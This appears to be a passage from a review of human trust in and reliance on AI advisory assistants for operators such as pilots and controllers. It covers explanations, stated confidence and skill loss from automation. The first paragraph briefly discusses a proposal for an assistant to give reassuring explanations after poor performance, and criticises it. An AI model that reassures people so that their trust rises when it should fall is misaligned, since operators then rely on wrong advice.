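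Even a correct estimate of the operator's trust would not be enough to determine how the assistant should respond, because low trust is a problem only if the advice is good. Fernando and colleagues include the AI's performance among the inputs, but one response they suggest to poor performance is a corrective, fallback or reassuring explanation to recover trust. A correction would help the operator, but reassurance would raise trust when it should fall.

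Explanations also tend to make people rely on AI advice more, whether it is right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations improved appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points overall. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (38%) as without them (40%), and the effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. People who saw explanations with examples adopted more right advice than people who saw which features had influenced the AI, but they rejected less wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

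The most promising evidence is in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which proposes giving people supporting explanations only when their trust is low, so that they consider advice they might otherwise dismiss. When trust is high, it proposes explaining why the AI might be wrong. In tests with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, this approach reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. One of the paper's hypotheses is about how explanations given only when trust is low compare with explanations given every time. None of the participants was flying an aircraft, and a pilot in an emergency may have no attention to spare for explanations.

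(The idea of supporting reliance is older than language models. Van Maanen, Wisse and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Reliance Support on Team Performance by Advising and Adaptive Autonomy*, developed two kinds of adaptive support for teams that lacked the time to track which information they could trust.)

A simpler approach is to show how confident the assistant is in each piece of advice and let the operator decide whether to follow it. This works only if the confidence is accurate. When the trivia players and their AIs disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers was little better than chance, and disagreements are when an operator most needs that confidence to be accurate.

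### Losing the skill to check

Operators need skill to reject wrong advice, and they may lose that skill if the assistant does the work. In 2014 Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. A pilot would use these thinking skills to notice that an assistant is wrong.

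A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland found a similar problem with AI. Before their clinics introduced an AI that highlights growths, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients. Afterward, they did so in 22% of patients when working without the AI. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop, but it measured performance on real patients.

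Neither study involved an assistant that adapts to its operator, and the two skill tests of adaptive automation that Johnson found gave different results. An adaptive assistant does regularly return work to the operator, but only when the work is easy. A controller whose assistant steps in at every peak would practise mainly in light and moderate traffic and might be least prepared for a full sector, where a failed assistant would leave the most to do. A trial could check this by having controllers handle a peak alone before using the assistant and again after several months with it. Until then, a control centre could schedule regular simulator sessions at peak traffic with the assistant switched off.
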